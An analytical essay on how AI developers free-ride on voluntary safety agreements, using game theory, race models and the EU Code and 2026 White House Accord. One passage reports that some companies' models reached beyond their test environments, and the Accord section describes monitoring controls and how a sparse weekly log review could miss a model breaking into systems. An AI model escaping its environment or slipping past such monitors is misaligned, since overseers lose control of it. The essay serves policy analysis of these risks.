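# Selective adoption and free-riding in voluntary AI safety agreements

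## Voluntary AI safety agreements and the ways firms can free-ride on them

A voluntary AI safety agreement is a set of written promises that several companies make about how they will build, test and release AI systems. No law requires a company to sign. The promises mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting its weights (the numerical files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and telling the public what the model can and cannot do. Each promise is called a provision, a company that has signed is a signatory, and a company in the same business that has not signed is an outsider.

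Since 2023 the largest AI developers have signed several voluntary safety agreements. None of them forces signatories to carry out every provision or rivals to join. A company can therefore free-ride by leaving the slow and expensive safety work to its rivals while still gaining from the public trust and the lower chance of disaster that the work brings.

### Between a company's own policy and a law

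Most large developers also have their own safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and can rewrite it without asking anybody. A law, by contrast, applies to every company within its reach, whether or not the company agrees to it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A joint agreement falls between the two. Several companies sign the same text, usually with a government as host, so a broken promise is easier to spot and more embarrassing. But a company can withdraw at any time and for any reason, as Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, and it then faces few immediate consequences unless governments and the public keep watch.

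Wildeford still defends such agreements as a stage on the way to law. His model is aviation, where airlines first adopted safety practices through industry associations and the US regulator later built formal rules on them. A practice that companies have already tried gives legislators some evidence that a rule would work. It can also matter in court before any new law exists, because judges in negligence cases often look at what comparable companies normally do. The Biden administration similarly described its commitments as a bridge to government action in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, left open whether the same commitments would help or block regulation.

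Voluntary AI safety agreements differ in who drafts them. Governments secured the 2023 and 2024 commitments from the companies. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice in a process with many interested parties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a signatory, had the idea and circulated the draft, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and administration officials helped to shape the text, according to Stan's (2026) *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, which drew on reporting by Semafor and Politico. Companies that write their own promises have an obvious motive to choose ones they can easily keep. This justifies only suspicion, since a company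 may also be more likely to keep a promise that it wrote and understands.

### Four agreements

| Agreement | Date | Signatories | Main provisions | Can a company sign parts separately? | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Testing by staff and outsiders; sharing of safety findings; protection of model weights; marking of AI-made audio and images; public reports on capabilities and limits | No, one list for all | None |
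| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 at first, more by February 2025 | A published safety framework for severe risks; no development or release of a model whose risks the company cannot sufficiently reduce | No, one text for all | None |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 10 July 2025 | 21 for the whole Code, plus xAI for one chapter | Chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security | Yes, by chapter | None in the Code itself; duties under the EU's AI Act apply whether or not a company signs |
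| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls; an internal team to check them; an external auditor; a board committee | No, one text for all | None |

The first seven signatories, in 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory the following summer, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The Seoul list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) extends beyond American developers to include Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Companies at Seoul also made the strongest promise in the table. According to the UK government's announcement of the agreement, they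 promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is not legally binding. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Trump's AI Accord*, found no penalties in the text, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification.

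The wording of a provision can give firms leeway, as can the lack of a penalty. Ee and O'Brien noted that the 2023 commitments defined frontier models as systems more powerful than the industry's current best, so the provisions tied to that definition covered no model already on sale at signing. They also found no explicit link between test results and release decisions, so a company could run the promised tests, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking any explicit promise.

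### Why safety is partly a public good

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company pays for its own safety measures in full, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so markets may supply too little safety. Each company also knows it will benefit from its rivals' spending on safety, which gives it less reason to spend.

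In the 2023 commitments, for example, companies promised to share what they learn about how malicious users get round a model's safeguards. Suppose that staff at one company spend weeks finding a trick that makes a chatbot produce instructions for a cyberattack, and that the same trick works on rival chatbots. That company alone pays their wages, but once it shares the finding, every rival can fix the flaw at a fraction of the cost, and potential victims are safer whether or not they use a chatbot themselves. A company can therefore read everyone else's findings, share none of its own, and gain as much as the company that did the work.

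But the company that found the trick also benefits by repairing its own product and avoiding a scandal, so it would do some of this work without an agreement. Guarding model weights is even more in a company's own interest, since a thief who copied them would have its core intellectual property. Companies can also keep some of the benefit among themselves. Five days after the 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, without the other three signatories. Blomquist and colleagues would class such a benefit as a club good, which members can use without depleting it and can withhold from others.

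So the incentive to free-ride should vary by provision and be weakest for those that a company would want to carry out for its own benefit.

### Staying out, signing part and doing part

A company can free-ride by not signing at all. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where other companies agreed to the Accord, but Stan reports that neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. AMD and Palantir also had executives at the lunch but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

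These companies are not necessarily all free-riders. An outsider free-rides only if it gains from the signatories' efforts without making a comparable effort itself, and Microsoft or Amazon might run the same controls without signing. Both had signed the three earlier agreements in the table. Conversely, Meta's chief executive drafted the Accord, but the company is not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code. A developer can sign an agreement in Washington but not one in Brussels, and so choose the terms that suit it.

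When an agreement has separate parts, a company can also sign only some of them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety and security chapter of the EU Code but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The European Commission notes that xAI must still show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on both subjects. Without an underlying law, a company that skipped a chapter would have no obligation to do what it requires.

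The remaining way to free-ride is to sign everything and then carry out only some of it. This is much harder to see from outside than signing only part of a text, which is public. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This is a single press report from less than six months after the summit, and it doesn't establish whether the companies were refusing or merely slow. Because partial performance comes to light only if somebody checks, researchers have begun to score companies provision by provision.

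Selective adoption usually means signing or carrying out only some of an agreement's provisions. In the extreme case, called symbolic adoption, a company joins in name but does not change its conduct at all. Such a company may be continuing poor practices, or it may already have been doing everything in the agreement, in which case it is hardly free-riding.

Adverse selection is a different problem, which affects who joins. Poor performers tend to join a programme because membership hides their record. If customers and officials can see who has signed but not how well each company behaves, signing helps companies with poor records most, while a company with a good reputation gains little from being grouped with them. A programme's members can end up performing worse than non-members if enough companies reason this way.

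Someone looking for adverse selection in the Accord could point out that three of its six signatories, namely Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments, as Mascellino reported. I̶t̶

 is weak evidence. A company can disclose only what it has detected, so an outsider with a clean record may just have looked less hard, and a company that has had such an incident also has an honest reason to want better controls.

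### Changed conduct or recorded conduct

A high compliance rate does not show that an agreement changed what companies do, because they may have done the same without it. Suppose ten companies promise outside testing when seven of them already do it, and a year later eight do. Compliance is 80 per cent, but only one company has changed its conduct. The agreement may have had a larger effect if some of the original seven would otherwise have dropped the testing to save money, but nobody can observe that directly.

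The Seoul commitments are a mixed case. Signatories had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* applied this to leading developers "unless they have already done so". That provision required nothing new of companies that already had a framework. The deadline seems to have prompted others to publish. Writing from the Paris summit, Wildeford listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, all of them Seoul signatories, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. The timing is decent evidence that the agreement affected when these companies published, and perhaps whether they did. It is much weaker evidence that the agreement changed how they train and release models, since a company can write a framework without changing either.

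The Accord may offer a clearer test because its signatories now have deadlines, which it lacked when they signed it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in early December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date. However, a company that already had an outside auditor in September could meet the auditor deadline without doing anything new.

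## Why a firm gains by leaving the costly provisions to others

An invented example with simple numbers shows how a company that cares only about its own profit would treat two provisions, one that mostly benefits others and one that pays for itself.

### A game with five developers

Imagine five equal developers and an agreement with two provisions. The payoffs are made-up units of profit:

- Provision A (say, outside testing that delays a release) costs a firm 3.5 and gives each of the five firms, itself included, a benefit of 1.
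- Provision B (say, guarding model weights) costs a firm 2 and gives that firm alone a benefit of 2.5.
- Signing the agreement brings a firm a reputation gain of 1.5, whatever it does afterwards.

Provision B earns a firm 0.5, so it does B with or without an agreement. Provision A costs it 3.5 and returns only 1, a loss of 2.5. Signing is free and worth 1.5. The firm therefore signs, does B, skips A and ends up with 2.

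| Number of the other four firms that do A | Payoff to a signatory that skips A | Payoff to a signatory that does A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.5 |

A firm gets 2.5 more by skipping A in every row, and the five firms are alike, so none of them does A. Yet if all five did it, each would have 3.5 instead of 2. Every firm has signed and carries out one of the two provisions, but the agreement has not changed what any of them does. Requiring signatories to accept A along with B would not be enough either, because a firm would lose 2.5 on A to gain 1.5 in reputation.

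This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. A large enough penalty removes the dilemma. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains environmental treaties using a two-country version in which a penalty of 2 for polluting makes it best for both countries to clean up. In the example above, the penalty for skipping A would have to exceed 2.5. No court can force countries to pay such a penalty, but companies can sign contracts that a court will enforce.

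### Why four firms cooperate and the fifth stays out

Each firm in that example decides alone. Economists who study cartels and treaties often assume instead that the members of a group choose what is best for the group, while outsiders choose what is best for themselves. They then work out how large a lasting group would be.

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, did this for a price cartel. Members hold back output to keep the price up, and an outsider sells as much as it likes at the higher price, so an outsider always earns more than a member. They called a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. They also quoted an older remark by the economist George Stigler that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in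 fact, except participation".

The same two conditions apply to provision A. If we leave out B and the reputation gain for now, each member of a group of *m* firms that does A receives *m* and pays 3.5, for a net gain of *m* − 3.5. Three members would lose 0.5 each, so a group of three would agree not to do A. Four members gain 0.5 each, and the fifth firm, which pays nothing, gains 4.

No firm then has a reason to join or leave. If one of the four left, the remaining three would stop doing A, and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to 0. If the outsider joined, its gain would fall from 4 to 1.5. A group of all five would not last, because any member could leave and raise its gain from 1.5 to 4.

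Even with the reputation gain added back, the fifth firm stays out, because it would get 3 inside the agreement and still gets 4 outside. (If the agreement took effect only once all five had signed, the fifth firm would have to join to get anything from A.) But the reputation gain does help the group form. Without it, no firm has a reason to join an agreement with fewer than three members, since one more signatory would still not make A worthwhile.

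Participation can be much lower than four out of five. In the main worked example of d'Aspremont and colleagues, the only stable cartel has three members, even in industries with many more firms. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied this kind of analysis to treaties that no third party can enforce. The FAO works through one of his models with ten identical countries, each of which earns 3,800 without a treaty and would earn 20,000 if all ten cooperated. Only three sign. They earn 4,600 each, while the outsiders earn 6,200. A fourth signatory would earn 5,600, so no outsider joins. The treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

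Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. But when many countries are involved, most sign only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that the agreement requires very little.

These models also leave out selective adoption. In them, a member either acts for the group or leaves, and d'Aspremont and colleagues acknowledged that they had excluded anything in between. But a signatory to a voluntary AI agreement can stay on the list, keep its reputation gain of 1.5 and quietly skip A, which saves it 2.5 as long as the other members don't notice. The group of four holds together only if members can see what the others do and would actually drop A if one of them skipped it.

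### When the weakest or the best firm decides the risk

So far we have assumed that every firm that does A adds the same amount to everyone's safety. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. Sometimes the smallest contribution decides the outcome, as with a sea wall around an island, which lets water in at its lowest stretch. In other cases only the largest contribution matters, as when several teams look for the same cure.

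Suppose A still costs 3.5 and still gives each firm 5 if everyone does it, but the benefit arises differently:

| What decides safety | Benefit to each firm | Best choice for a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1 for every firm that does A | Skip A |
| The weakest firm | 5 if all five do A, otherwise 0 | Do A only if sure of the other four |
| The best firm | 5 if at least one does A, otherwise 0 | Do A only if nobody else will |

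If the weakest firm determines the outcome, a firm no longer gains by free-riding. A firm that skips A when the others do it saves 3.5 but loses 5. It might still skip A for fear of spending 3.5 for nothing because another firm has dropped out. This is an assurance game, in which players want to cooperate if they are sure the others will.

If the best firm determines the outcome, one firm can do A alone and still gain 1.5, while the other four gain 5 each. Some firm therefore has a reason to do A, and the dispute is over which one. Blomquist and colleagues mention a related case, in which actors gain enough from a public good to supply it whether or not anyone else contributes. The economist Mancur Olson called this a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues were thinking of powerful states, but a dominant AI developer might be in the same position.

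A single AI agreement can cover all three kinds of risk. An attacker who needs just one poorly guarded chatbot will go to the firm with the weakest safeguards. Only one firm needs to discover a new safety technique, if it publishes what it finds. The chance that some model somewhere causes a serious accident probably depends more on all firms' combined effort.

The remedy depends on which game the firms are in. In an assurance game, good evidence that rivals are keeping their promises may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence changes nothing, because a firm would skip A even if it were certain that the other four were doing it. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, complained that writers on treaties often treat the hard problem as if it were the easy one. He added that one treaty can contain both. If members impose trade sanctions on outsiders,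 each country may want to join once enough others have, although each would still prefer to avoid the costly work that membership requires.

### A race with safety pledges

None of these games includes time, but AI developers care a great deal about being first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams that work either safely or unsafely in each round. Safe work costs 1 and moves a team forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. The teams split a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete about 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, which the teams share equally if they tie. But a team that wins by unsafe work may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

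Two unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better on average as long as the probability of that disaster is below one third. Above about 78 per cent, safe work prevails without intervention. (For an unsafe speed *s*, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).) The dilemma arises between these thresholds, where both teams would be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads because players in the model copy whichever strategy earns more.

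With these payoffs, the middle range contains both games described above. Up to a risk of roughly two thirds, a team gains by cutting corners even against a safe rival, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between two thirds and 78 per cent, a team would prefer to match a safe rival, but the danger of being the only slow team still pushes both towards unsafe work.

Han and colleagues then let the teams make a pledge to work safely, which takes effect only if both agree to it. A team can now follow one of five strategies:

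- refuse the pledge and work unsafely;
- refuse it and work safely anyway;
- make the pledge and cheat;
- make the pledge and keep it if the other team has pledged too, but leave any punishing to others;
- do the same and also punish a partner that cheats.

Punishment slows the cheat down, and it slows the punisher too. The teams that keep pledges work unsafely when the rival refuses to pledge.

When the risk is low, openly unsafe teams dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma range, teams that keep their pledges and punish cheats dominate. At higher risks, teams work safely without a pledge. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes the cheats. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not a team has pledged to work safely, suppresses it even at low risk, where both teams would have gained from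 working unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that penalties for broken pledges are essential, which is a problem for agreements that have none.

Parts of this carry over poorly to the real industry. In the model, a firm that refuses to pledge cannot free-ride on a pledging rival, because that rival stops being careful. This threat works poorly with five firms, since a developer can't build the same AI model carefully for one rival and carelessly for another. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the reckless team. When Han and colleagues describe unsafe work as collectively preferable at low risk, they count only the two racers, and "low" extends to a one-in-three chance of disaster. Anyone who counts harm to the public would set that threshold much lower. The case for penalties looks stronger, because a cheat's advantage over a partner that keeps its word does not depend on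 the threshold.

### Race models from 2026

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate free-riding from the wish to beat a rival. In the model, three developers each choose how much computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up, but finishing early makes a developer more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. Gan calculated how much a one-month delay must reduce the accumulated hazard to be worth accepting. The threshold is 0.25 per cent under a common rule for all three, but 8.3 per cent for a developer in a race. The higher figure is made up of 0.25 percentage points for impatience, 0.5 for ignoring the danger to the other two, and 7.5 for the developer's reduced chance of winning the prize.

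Rivalry therefore seems to matter much more than free-riding in the narrow sense, but their estimated shares depend heavily on the order of the calculation and on Gan's assumptions. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 per cent if he removes it second. The model starts from a scenario in which racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would race at the speed he had assumed. With a 25 per cent chance instead, the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. The figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

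In the five-firm example, this suggests that much of the 3.5 a firm loses by adopting A may come from falling behind its rivals. If all five adopted A together, nobody would fall behind, so the group would lose less than five times what one firm loses by adopting it alone. Each firm could still get ahead by skipping A, which is why Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold. If one developer cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three make the same cut. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord, whose audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work but do not change the incentive to speed up.

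Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about profit-seeking firms. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's technology exceeds a slowly rising level of safety. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, restraint serves them better than all-out racing. At levels in between, either outcome can persist, as in an assurance game. A leader benefits from slowing down when its rival is restrained, but in one of their numerical cases, a leader whose rival keeps racing would earn about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down than by racing on, so it races.

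Only the leader's position creates danger in this model, so it is close to the case where the weakest firm decides the outcome. Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can develop a new AI model for some time before a rival sees it, restraint at moderate levels of hazard survives only when that delay is short. Two developers who disagree about the danger may also think they are playing different games, and the more sceptical one will see less reason to hold back.

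Experiments with people give some support to the idea that players respond to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed choices by 338 people who played a similar race in pairs, with a maximum risk of setback of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Their preregistered predictions failed. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor a player's general taste for risk made a significant difference. But players were more likely to choose unsafe work after their opponent had done so, and tended to do so more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the main tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. People in an experiment also have far less at stake than a company's board.

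### Firms that care about safety or fear being sued

These firms are all narrowly selfish, but real firms may not be. Staff and founders may value safety for its own sake, and a company may fear paying damages after an accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

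In the five-firm example, each of these motives changes what a firm itself gets from doing A. The firm loses 2.5 on A. If its concern for safety, the damages it expects to avoid and the extra business a tested model brings are together worth more than 2.5 to it, it will do A, like B, with or without an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took account of a disaster's cost to society, which their model leaves out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between countries and includes another payoff that could change, the advantage of winning a safe race over losing one. Countries have less reason to hurry when that advantage is small.

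A weaker concern for safety can lead to less safety work than no concern at all. Suppose each firm gets satisfaction worth 0.8 from doing A, which lowers its net cost from 3.5 to 2.7. No firm will do A alone, but three firms acting together now gain 0.3 each, where before they would have lost 0.5. The other three will therefore continue if a fourth member leaves. The fourth does leave, because it gets 3 outside the group and only 2.8 inside, even with the reputation gain, so the stable group shrinks from four firms to three.

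## How a company signs or follows only part of an agreement

In the five-developer example, a firm signs the whole agreement and quietly skips the costly provision. Real agreements often offer less awkward ways to do this because their drafters leave room for it. Some let a company sign one chapter and ignore the rest. Others contain promises that are too vague for anyone to prove a breach or that apply only to future models. If a promise has no deadline or reporting requirement, a company can leave it unfulfilled for years without clearly breaking it.

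The EU Code of Practice openly allows a company to sign some chapters and not others. The White House Accord is the better example of vague and undated promises.

### What signing the EU Code brings

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties on every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signs the Code. The Code adds no duties, and the European Commission describes it as guidance on meeting the existing ones. Each of its three chapters covers a different group of these duties. The table condenses the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office, mentioned in the table, is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

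| Chapter | Providers concerned | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models, except for free open-source models without systemic risk | Keep a standard form on each model's design, training data and energy use; show it to the AI Office on request; give companies that build on the model what they need within 14 days |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | Collect only lawfully accessible web content; obey files such as robots.txt, in which websites refuse automated copying; limit infringing output; answer complaints from rights holders |
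| Safety and Security | Only providers of models with systemic risk | Write a framework for managing severe risks; test models before release; give outside evaluators access; proceed only if the risks are acceptable; report serious incidents |

Under the Act, only the most capable models carry "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A small developer whose models fall below that threshold has no legal duty that matches the third chapter, so it doesn't avoid any obligation by not signing that chapter.

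A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials then focus on whether the company follows the Code. A company that does not sign must tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing therefore brings a members-only benefit, mostly less paperwork and more trust from the regulator.

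Companies can sign some chapters of the Code and leave out others. *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission confirmed this on 17 July 2025, a week after publishing the Code. A company that leaves out a chapter can't use the Code as proof on that subject, but can still do so for the chapters it signs.

### Why xAI signed one chapter and Meta signed none

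Meta refused the whole Code the next day. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). He also claimed that the rules "will throttle" AI development, according to Cyber Daily.

The Commission maintains that the Code does not exceed the Act's scope. The disagreement may partly be about how detailed the Code is. The Act requires a provider to have a copyright policy, and the Code specifies what that policy should contain, including a ban on collecting material from websites that European authorities list as persistent infringers. A company that thinks a looser policy would satisfy a court gives up some freedom by signing. But this is an argument against the copyright chapter, and Meta could have signed the others without it.

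xAI chose to sign just one of the three chapters later in the month. In a post that Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quoted, the company said that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it. It described other parts of the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as an over-reach.

### Do companies sign the cheap parts?

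xAI chose the Safety and Security chapter, which is by far the most demanding of the three. This seems to go against the idea that companies adopt the easy provisions and leave the hard ones. A signatory has to finish its risk framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and submit a detailed report on the model before release. It must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with few safeguards. If an incident affects critical infrastructure, the signatory has two days to report it. These requirements look much harder to meet than filling in a documentation form, as another chapter requires.

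How burdensome a chapter is depends on the company. The copyright chapter limits what a developer can collect for training, and for a company that relies on scraped web pages, losing data could cost more than hiring safety staff. The documentation form covers training methods and dataset sources, which a company may want to keep from rivals even though the form need not be public. xAI had promised a safety framework at Seoul and published one, so it had begun part of the safety chapter's work before the Code existed.

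Nobody outside xAI knows what each chapter of the Code would have cost it. If we infer the costs from what the company refused, no evidence could disprove the theory that companies refuse costly provisions. A fair test would estimate the costs first, perhaps from how heavily each developer depends on scraped data, and then check which chapters each one signs. The Code can't provide that test because xAI is the only company that has signed just part of it.

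The simple version of the theory is also doubtful because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed every chapter, including the one on copyright, though they too need enormous amounts of training data. Perhaps they expected compliance to cost them less than xAI did, or valued good relations with Brussels more. xAI may also have meant what it said and objected to the copyright rules on principle. At most, we can conclude that a chapter's apparent difficulty is a poor guide to which companies will sign it.

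### What has changed since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office promised not to reproach recent signatories that had not yet carried out everything in the Code. A company that skipped a chapter still had the legal duty, but it faced no fine for neglecting it.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. xAI must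 therefore document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, even though it signed only one of the three chapters. By skipping the other two, it gave up only a ready-made way of proving that it meets these requirements.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Publishing a summary is not the most expensive duty in the Act, so the law seems to have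 had little effect on these companies during its year without enforcement. However, some may have been relying on a later deadline for older models.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to meet the requirements of its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code is becoming the practical standard even for companies that don't sign, and they gain less by refusing.

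In November the Commission also asked two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported this request and an open letter from three civil-society groups and several politicians and researchers. They complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

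That complaint matters for selective adoption because the Commission can easily see that xAI left two chapters unsigned, but would struggle to detect that a full signatory had tested a model carelessly. The enforcement steps reported so far are mostly requests for information, which Mondaq describes as a preliminary tool. Until the Commission has fined a company or taken a model off the market, companies can only guess what penalty they would face for neglecting a duty.

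### Wording that is hard to break

The White House Accord has no chapters, so a company accepts all of it or none. Five chief executives signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The provisions fill a single page. According to the long quotations in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they describe four layers of control:

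1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
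4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino summarises the Accord as telling companies what they "should" do, which sounds more like advice than a promise. The signatories go further near the end, declaring that each of their companies is "committed to doing this". One reading is that the advice is meant for every developer of frontier models and the commitment only for the six that signed. Either way, the Accord's adjectives leave each company to decide how much it has promised, since nobody has specified, for example, how "robust" the controls must be.

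The second and third layers contain a less obvious gap. The internal team and the auditor check whether the controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's only safeguard against a model breaking into other systems is that an employee reads a sample of its activity logs every Friday. The company would pass if the auditor confirmed that the employee does this every week. The Accord's wording does not require the auditor to assess whether a weekly reading is enough to catch a model that can break into a system within minutes.

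Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and testing method. None of the Accord's four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model, though the Seoul signatories had at least promised to do so in the extreme case.

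Even the far longer EU Code leaves important decisions to the company. Signatories may proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. They must, however, justify those criteria, include measurable levels of risk and send the full framework to the AI Office within five business days of completing it, so an official can object that a criterion is too lax. Under the Accord, by contrast, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to show them to the government or the public.

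Vague wording can have an honest purpose. Six rival companies would probably not have agreed on detailed testing rules at one lunch, and they promised to keep meeting to work out standards. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify" the measures in law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) noted that a new federal task force would report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October. If no detailed standards follow, the signatories will have had the publicity of a safety agreement while deciding for themselves what it requires.

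### Provisions that leave out existing models

A precise and demanding promise achieves little if it does not apply to the models people use. The scope of the 2023 White House commitments, for example, changed within two months. The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best. The version for the eight companies that joined in September covered only models more powerful than the same company's most advanced one.

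Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability, and a smaller developer with a model that scores 60 is about to release one that scores 80. The July wording would not require the developer to test the new model, since 80 is below 100, but the September wording would, since 80 is above 60. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have signed the July text without having any model that those provisions covered.

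The July wording also did not specify what date "current" referred to. If it meant July 2023, nearly every important model released since then has been in scope, but if it moved forward with the industry, the agreement applied only to a developer about to take the lead. Neither version covered models already on sale or new models weaker than the company's own best, even though a cheap and widely used model can also do harm.

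The AI Act contains a milder exemption, which gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Developers get time to document models they built before the rules existed, some of which will be obsolete by the deadline. But a company could also keep selling an older model for two years without meeting duties that apply to a rival's new one.

### Promises without dates or reports

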